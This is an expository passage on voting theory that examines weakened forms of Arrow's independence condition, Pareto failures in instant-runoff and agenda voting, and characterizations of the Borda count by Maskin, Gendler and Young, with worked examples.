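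Blau's condition treats all sets of the same size alike. In *Information and preference aggregation*, Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly (2000) tried a more flexible condition, in which each pair has its own list of relevant candidates that must leave out at least one candidate. They found that even a small relaxation of IIA "opens a floodgate of possibilities" for rules that satisfy Pareto and have no dictator.

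Suppose there are at least five candidates, two of them called a and b. If voter 3 prefers a to b, the social ranking copies voter 1's ballot, and otherwise it copies voter 2's. The social order of any pair then depends only on how voters rank that pair and a and b, which is at most four candidates. This rule has no dictator and respects every unanimous preference, but it gives a and b a special role, which would be hard to justify in an election.

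Suppose a rule treats candidates alike and puts a candidate first whenever every voter does. If there is even one pair, x and y, whose order never depends on where voters place some one candidate, full IIA follows. Mintz-Woo (2010) sets out Campbell and Kelly's 2007 proof in *Independence Weakening in Judgment Aggregation*. The ignored candidate cannot be x or y, because if every voter ranks x first and y second and then swaps them, the rule must swap them too. So it is a third candidate, and since candidates are treated alike, the rule can ignore any third candidate when it orders any pair. Blau's intermediate profile then shows that a rule that can ignore z and w separately can ignore both at once. Repeating this step shows that the order of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two.

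So if a rule treats candidates alike, respects unanimity and has no dictator, voters' opinions of every candidate must be able to affect the order of every pair. We cannot limit the departure from IIA by reducing the number of other candidates that can affect a pair's order, but we can still restrict how they affect it.

### Ties instead of reversals

Under the *weak independence* condition in Baigent's *Twitching Weak Dictators* (1987), if the social ranking puts x above y in one profile, it must not put y above x in any other profile where each voter orders x and y as in the first, though it may tie them. Baigent called this change to a tie a twitch, and saw allowing it as a modest step towards letting a candidate's position in voters' rankings affect the result.

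The Borda count and instant-runoff voting both violate even this condition. When two voters changed their ballots in the twelve-voter example, the Borda count reversed A and B, and instant-runoff voting reversed B and C, although no voter had reordered either pair.

With at least four candidates, any social ranking rule that has unrestricted domain and satisfies both Pareto and weak independence has a *weak dictator*, a voter such that whenever they prefer x to y, the social ranking puts x above y or level with it. Baigent stated the theorem for three or more candidates. Coban and Sanver report in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence* that Campbell and Kelly corrected this to four in 2000, by finding a rule for exactly three candidates that satisfies both conditions and treats all voters and all candidates alike.

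For any odd number of voters, one such rule ranks each pair by majority if the results form a ranking, and otherwise declares a three-way tie. It puts x above y only when a majority prefers x to y, so it never reverses a pair unless some voter has changed their order of that pair. It satisfies Pareto because a majority cycle among three candidates cannot include a unanimous preference for x over y. If majorities prefer y to z and z to x, at least one voter belongs to both majorities and so prefers y to x.

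With four candidates, a cycle can include a unanimous preference:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z | w |
| 2 | w | x | y | z |
| 3 | z | w | x | y |

All three voters prefer x to y, and majorities prefer y to z, z to w and w to x. A four-way tie would rank y equal to x, which would violate the Pareto principle.

The general proof looks for smaller and smaller groups with a veto, as Baigent's did. A group has a veto if the social ranking never puts y above x when all its members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, whichever candidates x and y are. By Pareto, the whole electorate has one. Now split any group with a veto into two parts and consider this profile:

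| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | x, w, y, z |
| Second part of the group | z, x, w, y |
| Everyone else | w, y, z, x |

The group's veto keeps x at least level with w. Everyone prefers w to y, so w is above y, and x is therefore strictly above y. This means z must be below x or above y. Only the first part prefers x to z, and only the second part prefers z to y, so one of the two parts has prevailed against all the other voters on one pair. By weak independence, the rule can never reverse that pair when the voters divide in the same way. Similar profiles extend this power to the other pairs, as in Arrow's proof, so that part has a veto too. We can keep splitting until a single voter is left, and a last profile shows that this voter's veto also holds when some of the others agree with them. The argument needs the fourth candidate, w, because without it x might only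 tie with y, and z could tie with both.

A weak dictator has less power than a dictator but is no more acceptable in an election. Suppose that a fourth candidate joins the twelve-voter example and that the weak dictator is one of the five voters who rank A first. Even if the other eleven all preferred C to A, C could at best tie with A. The rule also can't share this power by making every voter a weak dictator, because that would violate the Pareto principle. If one weak dictator ranked x, y, z and another ranked z, x, y, then z would tie with both x and y, so x would tie with y even if every voter preferred x to y. If the rule never declares ties, weak independence is the same as IIA.

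Coban and Sanver show that the weak dictator disappears if we weaken Pareto as well, so that a unanimous preference for x over y guarantees only that y does not finish above x. We can then follow the majority on each pair and turn every cycle into a tie, however many candidates there are. In the profile with three voters and four candidates, this rule ties all four. Coban and Sanver advise caution because the method works by imposing ties. I think this is a bad trade-off for an election, since an official would have to explain why y might win the tie-break over x when nobody prefers y.

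### The advantage-standard model

Holliday and Kelley keep Pareto and give up the full ranking instead. Their *advantage-standard model* replaces the fixed lead that they object to in IIA with a variable one. It uses two quantities for each pair:

- The advantage of x over y depends only on how voters order x and y. A natural choice is the margin, the number who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. The advantage of y over x is then the same number with the opposite sign.
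- The standard depends on everything in the profile except how voters order x and y, and is never below zero.

The rule puts x above y exactly when x's advantage over y exceeds the standard. Any rule that satisfies IIA fits the model with a standard of zero in every profile, so the model weakens IIA. But the model still implies Baigent's condition. If x finishes above y in one profile, x's advantage over y must be positive. In any other profile with the same votes on x and y, y's advantage over x is negative, so y cannot finish above x.

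The model is stricter than Baigent's condition because it does not allow the same change in the votes on x and y to help x against y in one profile and hurt it in another. Dodgson's method violates this requirement. It ranks candidates by how many swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots are needed to make each one the Condorcet winner, and candidates needing fewer swaps rank higher. Holliday and Kelley give two profiles of 43 voters with the same votes on x and z. In each, two voters move z above x and two others move x above z. In one profile, this moves z from below x to above x in Dodgson's ranking, and in the other it moves z from above x to below x.

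The model implies weak independence. With four or more candidates, a rule that fits the model, satisfies Pareto and always returns a full ranking would therefore have a weak dictator. To avoid this, Holliday and Kelley let the rule leave some pairs undecided. They drop the requirement that if x is not above y and y is not above z, then x is not above z. They still require that the result contain no cycle, so at least one candidate has nobody above them.

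The second concession alone would not have been enough if IIA were kept in full. Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that when there are at least as many candidates as voters, any rule that satisfies IIA, produces no cycles, treats candidates alike and never penalises a candidate for gaining support gives some voter a veto.

Holliday and Kelley show that three known rules fit their model. All three agree with the majority on every pair when there is no cycle, so in the twelve-voter example they put C above B and both above A. They differ in how they handle cycles, such as the one in this nine-voter profile:

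| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Here a beats b by a margin of 5, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1.

- The covering rule, which goes back to Donald Gillies in 1959, puts x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every candidate who beats x also beats y. In this profile it decides nothing. For example, a does not cover b, because c beats a but not b.
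- Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It puts a above b and b above c, then skips the majority for c over a.
- Split Cycle, developed by Holliday and Eric Pacuit, finds the smallest majority in each cycle and discards it. In this profile it agrees with Ranked Pairs. With more candidates it can decide fewer pairs, because a majority discarded from one cycle still counts when the rule looks for the weakest link in another.

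In the model, c's advantage over a is 1, while the standard under Ranked Pairs is 3, the smaller of the two margins on the path from a through b to c.

Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle both elect a here. They rank a above b and b above c, but leave a and c undecided. Ranking a above c would break weak independence. Suppose the two voters who rank b first move c to the top. No voter has changed the order of a and c, but c now beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and finishes above a. If the rule had originally ranked a above c, it would have reversed the pair.

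Arrow defended the full ranking by arguing that society has to choose something. Holliday and Kelley reply that it can choose from the candidates who have nobody ranked above them, and that a full ranking can also end in a tie for first place. They add that Arrow's argument for a consistent ranking supports only a weaker requirement. If we divide the options into groups, choose from each group and then choose among the survivors, the final choice should not depend on how we divided the options. The covering rule meets that requirement.

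This seems to me a good reply when an election is for one person, since few voters need to know who came fourth. But more elections then need a tie-break, especially under the covering rule, which leaves all three candidates in contention in the nine-voter example. If officials need a complete order, the model cannot provide one without bringing back the weak dictator.

### Weakenings that leave usable rules

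A rule that always returns a full ranking, satisfies Pareto and gives no voter special power must therefore sometimes reverse x and y even though no voter has reordered them, at least when there are four or more candidates. We can still limit when this happens, in two main ways.

One way to relax independence is to let more of the information on the ballots count, but only information of a specified kind. The advantage-standard model does this by letting the rest of the profile set the standard, though the rest of the profile cannot reverse a ranking. Copeland's method goes further and orders x and y by how each fares against all the other alternatives. In *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, a survey of more than forty results, Chebotarev and Shamis (1997) list several in which a relaxed form of IIA helps characterize Copeland's method or a version of the Borda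 count. Maskin proposes another condition of this kind, modified IIA, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, and the Borda count satisfies it.

The other way to weaken independence is to let the rule respond freely to changed ballots and restrict only what happens when certain candidates drop out. The restriction cannot cover every candidate if the rule decides two-candidate elections by majority, as both the Borda count and instant-runoff voting do. If it covered all of them, we could delete candidates until only two remained, so the full ranking would have to agree with the majority on every pair. That is impossible when majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. But a restriction on selected deletions can be consistent. One version, Peyton Young's local IIA, helps to single out the Young–Kemeny rule. Instant-runoff voting satisfies a narrower version, bottom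 independence, which protects the order of the other candidates only when the last-place candidate drops out.

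## How do the Borda count and instant-runoff voting satisfy Pareto?

The Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle for every pair of candidates. Instant-runoff voting never elects y if every voter prefers x to y, but its full ranking can place y level with or above x when nobody ranks either of them first. A suitable tie-break prevents this. Some familiar procedures do violate Pareto, including the series of majority votes that many parliaments use to choose between versions of a bill.

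### The Borda count

Suppose every voter ranks x above y. Under the Borda count, each ballot then gives x one point more than y, plus another point for every candidate the voter places between them. With n voters, x finishes at least n points ahead of y, so the social ranking puts x above y.

For example, suppose the five voters who rank A, C, B in the twelve-voter example switch to C, A, B, so that everybody prefers C to A. C now has 20 points, B has 11 and A has 5. C leads A by 15 because it gets one more point than A on each of the twelve ballots, plus an extra point on each of the three that rank C, B, A.

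The same result follows from the definition of the Borda score in Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010), in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. Suppose every voter ranks x above y. A voter who ranks y above z must also rank x above z, so x gets a point wherever y does. Each voter also gives x a point for beating y, so x has the higher score. The argument relies on each voter having a coherent ranking, which is the information that Saari criticises IIA for discarding.

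Any other set of points also satisfies Pareto if the points fall with every step down the ballot. Plurality rule gives one point for first place and none for any other, so a second place counts the same as a last place. Instant-runoff voting has the same limitation in each round, because it counts only the top remaining candidate on each ballot.

### The instant-runoff winner

Suppose again that every voter ranks x above y. If y is eliminated before x, y ranks below x. The harder case is when x is eliminated first.

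Because every ballot ranks x above y, y has no first places while x remains. If x is eliminated before y, x must have no first places either, since the rule eliminates a candidate with the fewest. No ballots transfer, so y still has none. For the same reason, any candidate eliminated after x but before y has no first places and transfers no ballots. But every ballot always counts for some remaining candidate, so at least one candidate with votes outlasts y, and y cannot win.

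This proof works however the officials break ties. It also shows that the exception for the full ranking is narrow. A candidate's number of first places never decreases while that candidate stays in the race, so x can be eliminated before a candidate whom every voter likes less only if nobody ranked x first on the original ballots.

### Candidates with no first places

If all twelve voters rank A first, B second and C third, then B and C have no first places, so they tie for elimination. If C is eliminated first, the social ranking is A, B, C. If B is eliminated first, it is A, C, B, even though every voter prefers B to C.

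Plurality rule has a similar problem, because it ranks B and C as tied. Maskin argues that plurality rule satisfies Pareto because a candidate whom everyone prefers to another must have more first places. He concedes in a footnote that this candidate might have no first places, but sets the case aside as a "small qualification". He also says it is easy to check that instant-runoff voting satisfies Pareto, but its full ranking needs the same qualification.

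The voters don't have to agree on everything for the problem to arise. Suppose there are five candidates and these are the top three places on twelve ballots:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | D | E |
| 4 | B | D | E |
| 3 | C | D | E |

D beats A by 7 to 5, B by 8 to 4, C by 9 to 3 and E by 12 to 0, which makes D the Condorcet winner. But neither D nor E has any first places, so a coin toss could put D last, below E, even though every voter prefers D to E.

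In an election for a single office, this affects only the order of the losers. It matters more if the ranking must also supply a replacement for the winner, as Arrow intended. If all twelve voters rank A first, B second and C third, a coin toss could put C second in the final ranking. If A then withdrew, the office would go to C even though every voter prefers B. Recounting the ballots without A would instead elect B, who would then have all twelve first places.

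Ties of this kind are most common when voters largely agree. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, simulated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, using ballots scattered around a central ranking. When ballots differed from that ranking on an average of 15 percent of candidate pairs or fewer, many candidates had no first places. Ties then occurred in more than half of the instant-runoff rounds, and the resulting rankings depended heavily on the random tie-break. With completely random ballots, instant-runoff voting still averaged about two rounds with ties per election, compared with about 0.2 for the Borda count. These ties threaten Pareto only when every voter prefers one of the tied candidates to another. The ballots were also artificial, and in a public election most candidates can give themselves a first place by voting for themselves.

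### Ways of handling the ties

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) uses a version of instant-runoff voting that needs no tie-break because it removes all the candidates with the fewest first places at once. When everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, B and C have no first places, so they are removed together and finish tied. This version therefore fails Pareto as defined here, but it satisfies the weaker condition that y never finishes above x when everyone prefers x to y.

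Eliminating all tied candidates at once can do more harm than the problem it addresses. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, three voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and two rank c, b, a, so b and c tie for fewest first places. If only one of them is eliminated, the other receives its ballots and beats a by 4 to 3. If both are eliminated, a wins, even though four of the seven voters rank a last.

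A second convention, *parallel-universes tie-breaking*, returns every ranking that some way of breaking the ties would produce. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014) adopt it in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. Under this convention, instant-runoff voting returns two rankings for twelve identical ballots A, B, C: A, B, C and A, C, B. Freeman and colleagues therefore require only that when all the ballots are the same, the shared ranking is among those returned. Boehmer and colleagues restate the 2014 result with a stricter condition, that the shared ranking be the only one returned. Instant-runoff voting fails this condition in the example.

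Every winner in such a list satisfies Pareto, because the proof for the winner holds under any tie-break. But an election needs one winner, and the list may contain several. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) reports that 9.2 percent of the profiles in PrefLib, a library of preference data, have more than one possible instant-runoff winner. Finding all the possible winners is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

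The better remedy is to break ties by looking further down the ballots. *The vote Package* (2021) describes election software that does this when comparing earlier counts has not separated the tied candidates. It compares their numbers of first preferences, then second preferences, and so on. If all twelve voters rank A first, B second and C third, B and C tie on first preferences, but B has twelve second preferences and C has none, so C is eliminated.

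This tie-break always favors x when every voter prefers x to y. Any ballot that has y in its top two, top three or any other number of top places also has x there. So at the first place where x and y have different totals, x must have the higher one. The totals must differ somewhere, because x's average position is better than y's. The rule therefore removes y before x whenever they tie, and the full ranking satisfies Pareto. Comparing the tied candidates' Borda scores on the original ballots would also work, as would drawing one ballot at random and following its order, since every ballot has x above y.

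Comparing earlier counts cannot separate candidates who have had no votes at any stage. *The Australian Vote* (2025) explains that Australian rules generally settle ties by going back to the most recent stage at which the candidates had different totals, and by lot if there is no such stage. If B and C have never had any votes, their order is decided by lot, which may put C above B.

### Majority votes on an agenda

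It may seem that any rule built from fair majority votes must respect a unanimous preference. A committee of three shows otherwise. Its members have four options, and their ballots are those of the four-candidate cycle in the discussion of weak independence, with new letters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | B | A |
| 2 | A | X | Y | B |
| 3 | B | A | X | Y |

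The committee votes on two options at a time. The loser drops out and the winner faces the next option on the agenda:

| Vote | Winner | Voters for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| X against A | A, by 2 to 1 | 2 and 3 |
| A against B | B, by 2 to 1 | 1 and 3 |
| B against Y | Y, by 2 to 1 | 1 and 2 |

The committee adopts Y, although all three members prefer X to Y. A different majority supports each decision, and the committee eliminates X before comparing it with Y.

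Neither the Borda count nor instant-runoff voting would choose Y. The Borda count gives X 6 points, A 5, B 4 and Y 3. X's three-point lead over Y is the smallest possible when three voters all rank X above Y. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Y immediately because no voter ranks it first. X, A and B then tie with one first place each, so the tie-break decides which of them wins.

The outcome of the committee's procedure depends on the order of the votes. There are twelve agendas, since the order within the first pair makes no difference. Five elect A, three elect B, three elect X and only the committee's agenda elects Y. A Condorcet winner would win under all twelve. In the original twelve-voter example, C would therefore win whatever the order, whereas instant-runoff voting eliminates C first. So a procedure can always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one and still violate Pareto when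 there is a cycle.

With an odd number of voters, the failure requires at least four options. With three, Y could win only if A beat X and Y then beat A, but we have seen that a majority cycle among three options cannot include a unanimous preference.

According to Miller (2015) in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Anglo-American legislatures generally use agendas of this type, in which options face one another in pairs. Legislators who look ahead can avoid the bad result in the example. Voter 3 likes B best but can see that B would lose to Y, voter 3's least favorite option. If voter 3 votes for A in the second round, A survives and then beats Y by 2 to 1. The committee adopts A, and no other option is better for all three members.

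Looking ahead doesn't help in every sequential procedure. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that voters who settle a series of yes-or-no issues one at a time, with perfect foresight and knowledge of one another's preferences, can still end up with a combination that everyone likes less than almost every other combination. The paper also shows that changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent such results.

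Felsenthal compared 17 procedures for electing one candidate and found that three can elect a candidate even when every voter prefers the same rival. The first is pairwise voting on an agenda, and the second is Schwartz's method, which chooses from the smallest set of candidates whom nobody outside the set can beat. In the committee example, that set contains all four options, including Y. The third is approval voting, in which voters mark as many candidates as they like. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, then c, a, b, d, then d, a, b, c, and each marks their top three. Candidates a and b tie with three marks each, so a random tie-break could elect b, although every voter prefers a to b. A tie again hides a unanimous preference, but under approval voting it can decide who wins.

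How much these failures count against a procedure depends partly on whether it matters that they are rare. Felsenthal calls the possibility of such a result a "cardinal sin" and thinks it should disqualify a procedure, however unlikely the result is. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) examined five paradoxes, including one about winners under sequential elimination, and his simulations with random ballots suggested that the more extreme forms are exceedingly unlikely in practice. But simulations with random ballots don't show how people choose agendas. None of the three committee members would pick the agenda that elects Y, since they all prefer X and three other agendas elect X. The risk comes from a chair who doesn't share the members' preferences, or from standing orders that fix the sequence before anyone knows what the members want.

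## Which part of independence does the Borda count keep?

The Borda count keeps modified IIA, which requires the social order of x and y to stay the same if no voter reorders them or changes how many candidates separate them. This rules out the usual kind of vote splitting, in which a newcomer takes first-place rankings from a similar candidate, but a candidate whom voters place between x and y can still change their social order and even who wins.

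In the twelve-voter example, C has 15 points, B has 11 and A has 10. Suppose two of the four voters who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. A gains a point from each of them and passes B by 12 points to 11, while C falls to 13 and still wins. All twelve voters order A and B as they did before, so the Borda count violates IIA. A passes B only because two voters no longer place C between them.

### Counting the candidates in between

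The points a ballot gives x and y differ by one more than the number of candidates between them. Adding these differences over all the ballots gives x's lead over y. For B and A in the original example, the sum looks like this:

| Voters | Ballot | B's lead over A on each ballot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, C, B | −2 | −10 |
| 4 | B, C, A | +2 | +8 |
| 3 | C, B, A | +1 | +3 |
| 12 | | | +1 |

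When two voters change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, each adds 1 point to B's lead over A instead of 2. That lead falls from +1 to −1, so A overtakes B.

Modified IIA allows this change because the number of candidates between B and A has changed on two ballots. If every ballot keeps the order of two candidates and the number of candidates between them, it contributes the same amount to one candidate's lead over the other. The size of the lead therefore cannot change, so the Borda count satisfies modified IIA.

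Maskin first proposed a weaker version in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020). It applies only if the same candidates lie between x and y, while the later version requires only the same number of candidates between them. Suppose a voter's ranking changes from x, z, y, w to x, w, y, z. The earlier version lets this change affect the order of x and y, but the later one does not, because one candidate separates them on both ballots. With three candidates, the two versions are the same.

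Donald Saari had proposed essentially the later condition in the 1990s and called it *intensity of binary independence*. He measured the intensity of a voter's preference between two candidates by the number of candidates ranked between them, and required society's ranking of the pair to depend only on how each voter ranks the two and with what intensity. *Explaining the Impossible*, a textbook chapter on Arrow's theorem, discusses the condition under Saari's name.

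Plurality rule and instant-runoff voting both violate modified IIA. Under plurality rule, B overtakes A in the twelve-voter example if the three voters who rank C, B, A move C to the bottom, even though B stays directly above A on all three ballots. Under instant-runoff voting, C replaces B as the winner if two of the five voters who rank A, C, B move A to the bottom, even though C stays directly above B on both ballots.

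### Does a candidate in between show a stronger preference?

Maskin's case for letting these positions count is that they are evidence of how strongly voters feel. Suppose 100 voters choose among x, y and z, and compare two possible sets of ballots:

| 45 voters | 55 voters | Borda points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | x 145, y 110, z 45 | x |
| x, y, z | y, x, z | y 155, x 145, z 0 | y |

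The 45 voters prefer x to y in both rows. In the first row they rank z between x and y, which suggests that they see a large difference between the two. Their ranking in the second row doesn't suggest this. The Borda count therefore elects x in the first row, even though 55 voters rank y first, and elects y in the second.

A voter's ranking is the only available evidence of how strongly they feel about the candidates. We could ask voters directly, but Maskin argues that nobody could check the answers. We can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but no similar experiment reveals how strong the preference is. Offering lotteries between candidates would measure attitudes to risk, not strength of preference. Voters asked directly would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two candidates.

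To show that this evidence has some value, Maskin imagines a spectator who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates. A voter assigns each candidate a number, or utility, and the spectator considers every assignment of a given set of numbers to x, y and z equally likely. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*. Maskin proves that the expected difference in utility between x and y is then larger if the voter ranks z between them than if not.

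For example, suppose the voter's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0. If z lies between x and y, then x and y have 10 and 0, a difference of 10. If z is at the bottom, they have 10 and 6, a difference of 4. If z is at the top, they have 6 and 0, a difference of 6. Top and bottom are equally likely, so x and y differ by 5 on average when z is not between them.

With three candidates, this average is always half the difference when z is between x and y, because the two smaller differences add up to the larger one. The Borda count gives x a lead of 2 points when z is between them and 1 point when it isn't, so its points match the expected strengths exactly.

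With four candidates, the match is no longer guaranteed. If a voter's utilities are 10, 9, 1 and 0, the average difference in utility between two candidates is 10 when two others rank between them, 9 when one does and about 3.3 when none do. The Borda count treats these differences as 3 to 2 to 1, but the true ratio is 3 to 2.7 to 1. Exchangeability supports the claim that more candidates in between indicate a stronger preference on average, but not that each one adds the same amount.

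Exchangeability is also hard to accept once we know who is running. Suppose x and z belong to the same party and have almost identical policies, while y belongs to another party. One voter rates x at 100, z at 99 and y at 0. Another rates z at 100, x at 99 and y at 0. Both prefer x to y by almost the same amount, but the Borda count gives x a two-point lead over y on the first ballot and a one-point lead on the second, because the voters differ slightly over x and z.

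Maskin defends the assumption by arguing that a society chooses its rule long before it knows who the candidates will be. Any of the three could turn out to be the odd one out, so the assumption is reasonable even if particular elections are lopsided. This works as a claim about averages, but it has two problems. First, the ballots may show that x and z are similar, for example if every voter ranks them side by side, and modified IIA does not allow the rule to use that pattern. Second, people decide whether to stand after the society has chosen the rule. If a party can gain by entering a candidate whom voters will place between its leader and a rival, positions on the ballot partly reflect the party's tactics.

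The argument also requires a way to compare voters. Under the Borda count, one voter who ranks x two places above y cancels two voters who rank y one place above x. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, object that the utilities implied by Borda points take an "arbitrary form" that depends only on rank, and that the method assumes all voters share them. Maskin replies that none of the axioms involves comparisons between people, and that this two-for-one exchange rate follows only from the axioms taken together. His reply explains where the rate comes from, but a voter with mild preferences still counts as much as a passionate one who submits the same ballot.

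Nitzan and Nitzan then accept Borda points as a measure of intensity and compare how far majority rule disregards a minority's stronger preference with how far the Borda count overrides a majority. In one of their examples, two voters rank w directly above x and a third ranks x three places above w. In total, x has 3 points and w has 2. Following the majority ignores x's one-point lead, which is a third of x's score, so the loss is 1/3. Following the Borda count ignores w's one-vote majority, which is half of w's two votes, so the loss is 1/2. They average such losses over possible profiles, weighting the two principles equally, and conclude that majority rule does better. The result depends on how they define the losses, but it shows that valuing intensity does not automatically favour the Borda count.

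### Maskin's theorem

Maskin's main result does not depend on the argument about utilities. It states that, given some other conditions that nearly every familiar rule meets, the Borda count is the only social ranking rule that satisfies modified IIA. The theorem assumes so many voters that only the share holding each ranking matters, and no voter may rank two candidates level. It has seven conditions. Two are unrestricted domain and modified IIA. Three more are the properties May used to single out majority rule: equal treatment of voters (*anonymity*), equal treatment of candidates (*neutrality*) and a positive response to support (*positive responsiveness*). The last two are:

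- Ranking consistency: if we divide the electorate into groups and the rule returns the same ranking without ties for each group, the candidate at the top of that ranking also comes first, alone, in the whole electorate.
- Continuity: if x is level with or above y in a series of profiles that get closer and closer to some final profile, x is level with or above y in the final profile too.

The list omits the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship because they follow from the conditions on it. Maskin requires positive responsiveness only for profiles in which every voter ranks x or y first, so that plurality rule can also satisfy it. Modified IIA extends positive responsiveness to all profiles, because we can move x, y and everything between them to the top of a ballot without changing the number of alternatives between x and y.

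The simplest case shows how the conditions produce Borda's points. Suppose voters may submit only the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, and a third of them choose each:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | x | y | z |
| 1/3 | y | z | x |
| 1/3 | z | x | y |

Suppose the rule put x above y here. If we rename the candidates on every ballot so that x becomes y, y becomes z and z becomes x, then by neutrality the rule must put y above z in the new profile. But the new profile contains the same three rankings in the same shares, so by anonymity the result must be the same as before. Renaming again puts z above x, which completes a cycle. The same argument rules out y above x, so x and y must tie.

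The rankings x, y, z and z, x, y both place x directly above y. By modified IIA, we can therefore switch any number of voters between these two rankings without breaking the tie. So the rule ties x and y whenever exactly two thirds of voters prefer x to y. By positive responsiveness, x finishes above y if the share is larger and below y if it is smaller.

The Borda count gives the same answer. Each voter who prefers x to y gives x a one-point lead, and each of the others gives y a two-point lead because z lies in between. The two sides balance when twice as many voters prefer x, as when eight of twelve voters prefer x and four prefer y. Although the conditions don't involve points, they imply that a preference with one candidate in between counts twice as much as a preference with none.

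When voters can submit only these three rankings, Borda satisfies even Arrow's full condition, because a voter's order of x and y determines whether z is between them. Borda violates it only when voters can also submit other rankings.

For the case where voters may submit any of the six rankings of three candidates, Maskin starts from four profiles in which symmetry forces a tie between x and y. In two of them, voters are split evenly among the three rankings of a cycle, with one profile for each direction of the cycle. In the other two, half the voters rank x above y and half rank y above x by the same distance. Maskin shows that every profile in which the Borda count ties x and y is a mixture of these four, once we allow z to move between the top and bottom of a ballot, which modified IIA permits.

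Maskin then combines the parts using ranking consistency, which applies only if they all have the same ranking without ties. So he changes a tiny share of ballots in each part, first so that x leads in every part and then so that y does. The combined electorate ranks x ahead in the first case and y ahead in the second. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that x and y tie in the original combined electorate. Positive responsiveness determines the result for the remaining profiles.

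Maskin also shows that none of the theorem's conditions can be dropped. A rule that gives some voters more points to award violates only anonymity, and one that gives a particular candidate a bonus violates only neutrality. Instant-runoff voting violates only modified IIA, so anyone using the theorem's conditions to choose between it and the Borda count has only that one to consider.

### How much depends on the other conditions?

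With three candidates, Maskin's theorem holds only if ranking consistency is assumed. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) built a rule that satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle but sometimes reverses the Borda result.

The rule divides ballots into two groups. The rankings x, y, z and y, z, x and z, x, y go round the candidates in one direction, and the other three rankings go round in the opposite direction. The rule multiplies the Borda points on each ballot by 2 plus the share of voters in the same group, so ballots in the larger group count for more. In an election adapted from Gendler's example, 31 voters submit these ballots:

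| Voters | Ballot | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | x, y, z | 2 + 27/31 |
| 8 | y, z, x | 2 + 27/31 |
| 4 | y, x, z | 2 + 4/31 |

The ordinary Borda count puts y ahead of x by 43 points to 42. With the multipliers, x leads y by about 117.6 to 117.5.

The rule satisfies modified IIA because, with three candidates, a voter's order of x and y and the number of candidates between them determine which group the ballot belongs to. If x is directly above y, or y is above x with z in between, the ballot belongs to the first group. Otherwise it belongs to the second. But ranking consistency excludes rules of this kind, because the multipliers depend on the make-up of the whole electorate, so combining two electorates changes the weight of the ballots in each.

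Gendler's rule shows that modified IIA and equal treatment do not by themselves imply the Borda count when there are three candidates, though nobody is likely to propose the rule for a real election.

Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that with four or more candidates and any finite number of voters, only three social ranking rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality. They are the Borda count, the Borda count with its ranking reversed, and a permanent tie among all the candidates. Of these, only the Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle. The theorem doesn't assume ranking consistency or continuity, and it answers a question Maskin had left open, whether the result holds without an infinite electorate.

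A three-voter profile with four candidates shows how the proof works:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | w | z | y |
| 2 | z | w | y | x |
| 3 | y | w | x | z |

Voter 1 ranks x three places above y, while voters 2 and 3 rank y above x by one place and two places. The same pattern appears when we compare y with z, where one voter ranks y three places higher and the other two rank z one and two places higher, and again when we compare z with x. By anonymity, neutrality and modified IIA, all three comparisons must have the same result. If x beat y, then y would beat z and z would beat x, so all three must tie. One preference of three places therefore balances opposing preferences of one place and two places, as it does when we add up Borda points.

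Gendler combines ties like this one to show that x and y must tie whenever their Borda scores are equal, and that the result for the pair must be the same in every profile where x has the higher score. This gives the three surviving rules: one always ranks the higher-scoring candidate above the other, one always ranks it below, and one always ties the two.

For an infinite electorate, the theorem needs a further technical condition to exclude some artificial rules, but the Pareto principle again singles out the Borda count. So the Borda count is the only rule that combines modified IIA with a full ranking of four or more candidates, equal treatment and respect for unanimous preferences.

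### Young's earlier route to the same rule

Peyton Young had singled out the Borda count in 1974 without using any form of IIA. Young studied voting rules, which name a winner or several tied winners, and let the size of the electorate vary. His central condition is *consistency*, which requires that if two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, the two groups voting together must elect exactly those winners.

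Young added three milder conditions. The rule must treat candidates alike. If there is only one voter, it must elect that voter's favourite. Under the third condition, *cancellation*, all the candidates must tie if the voters are evenly split on every pair of candidates. The Borda count is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

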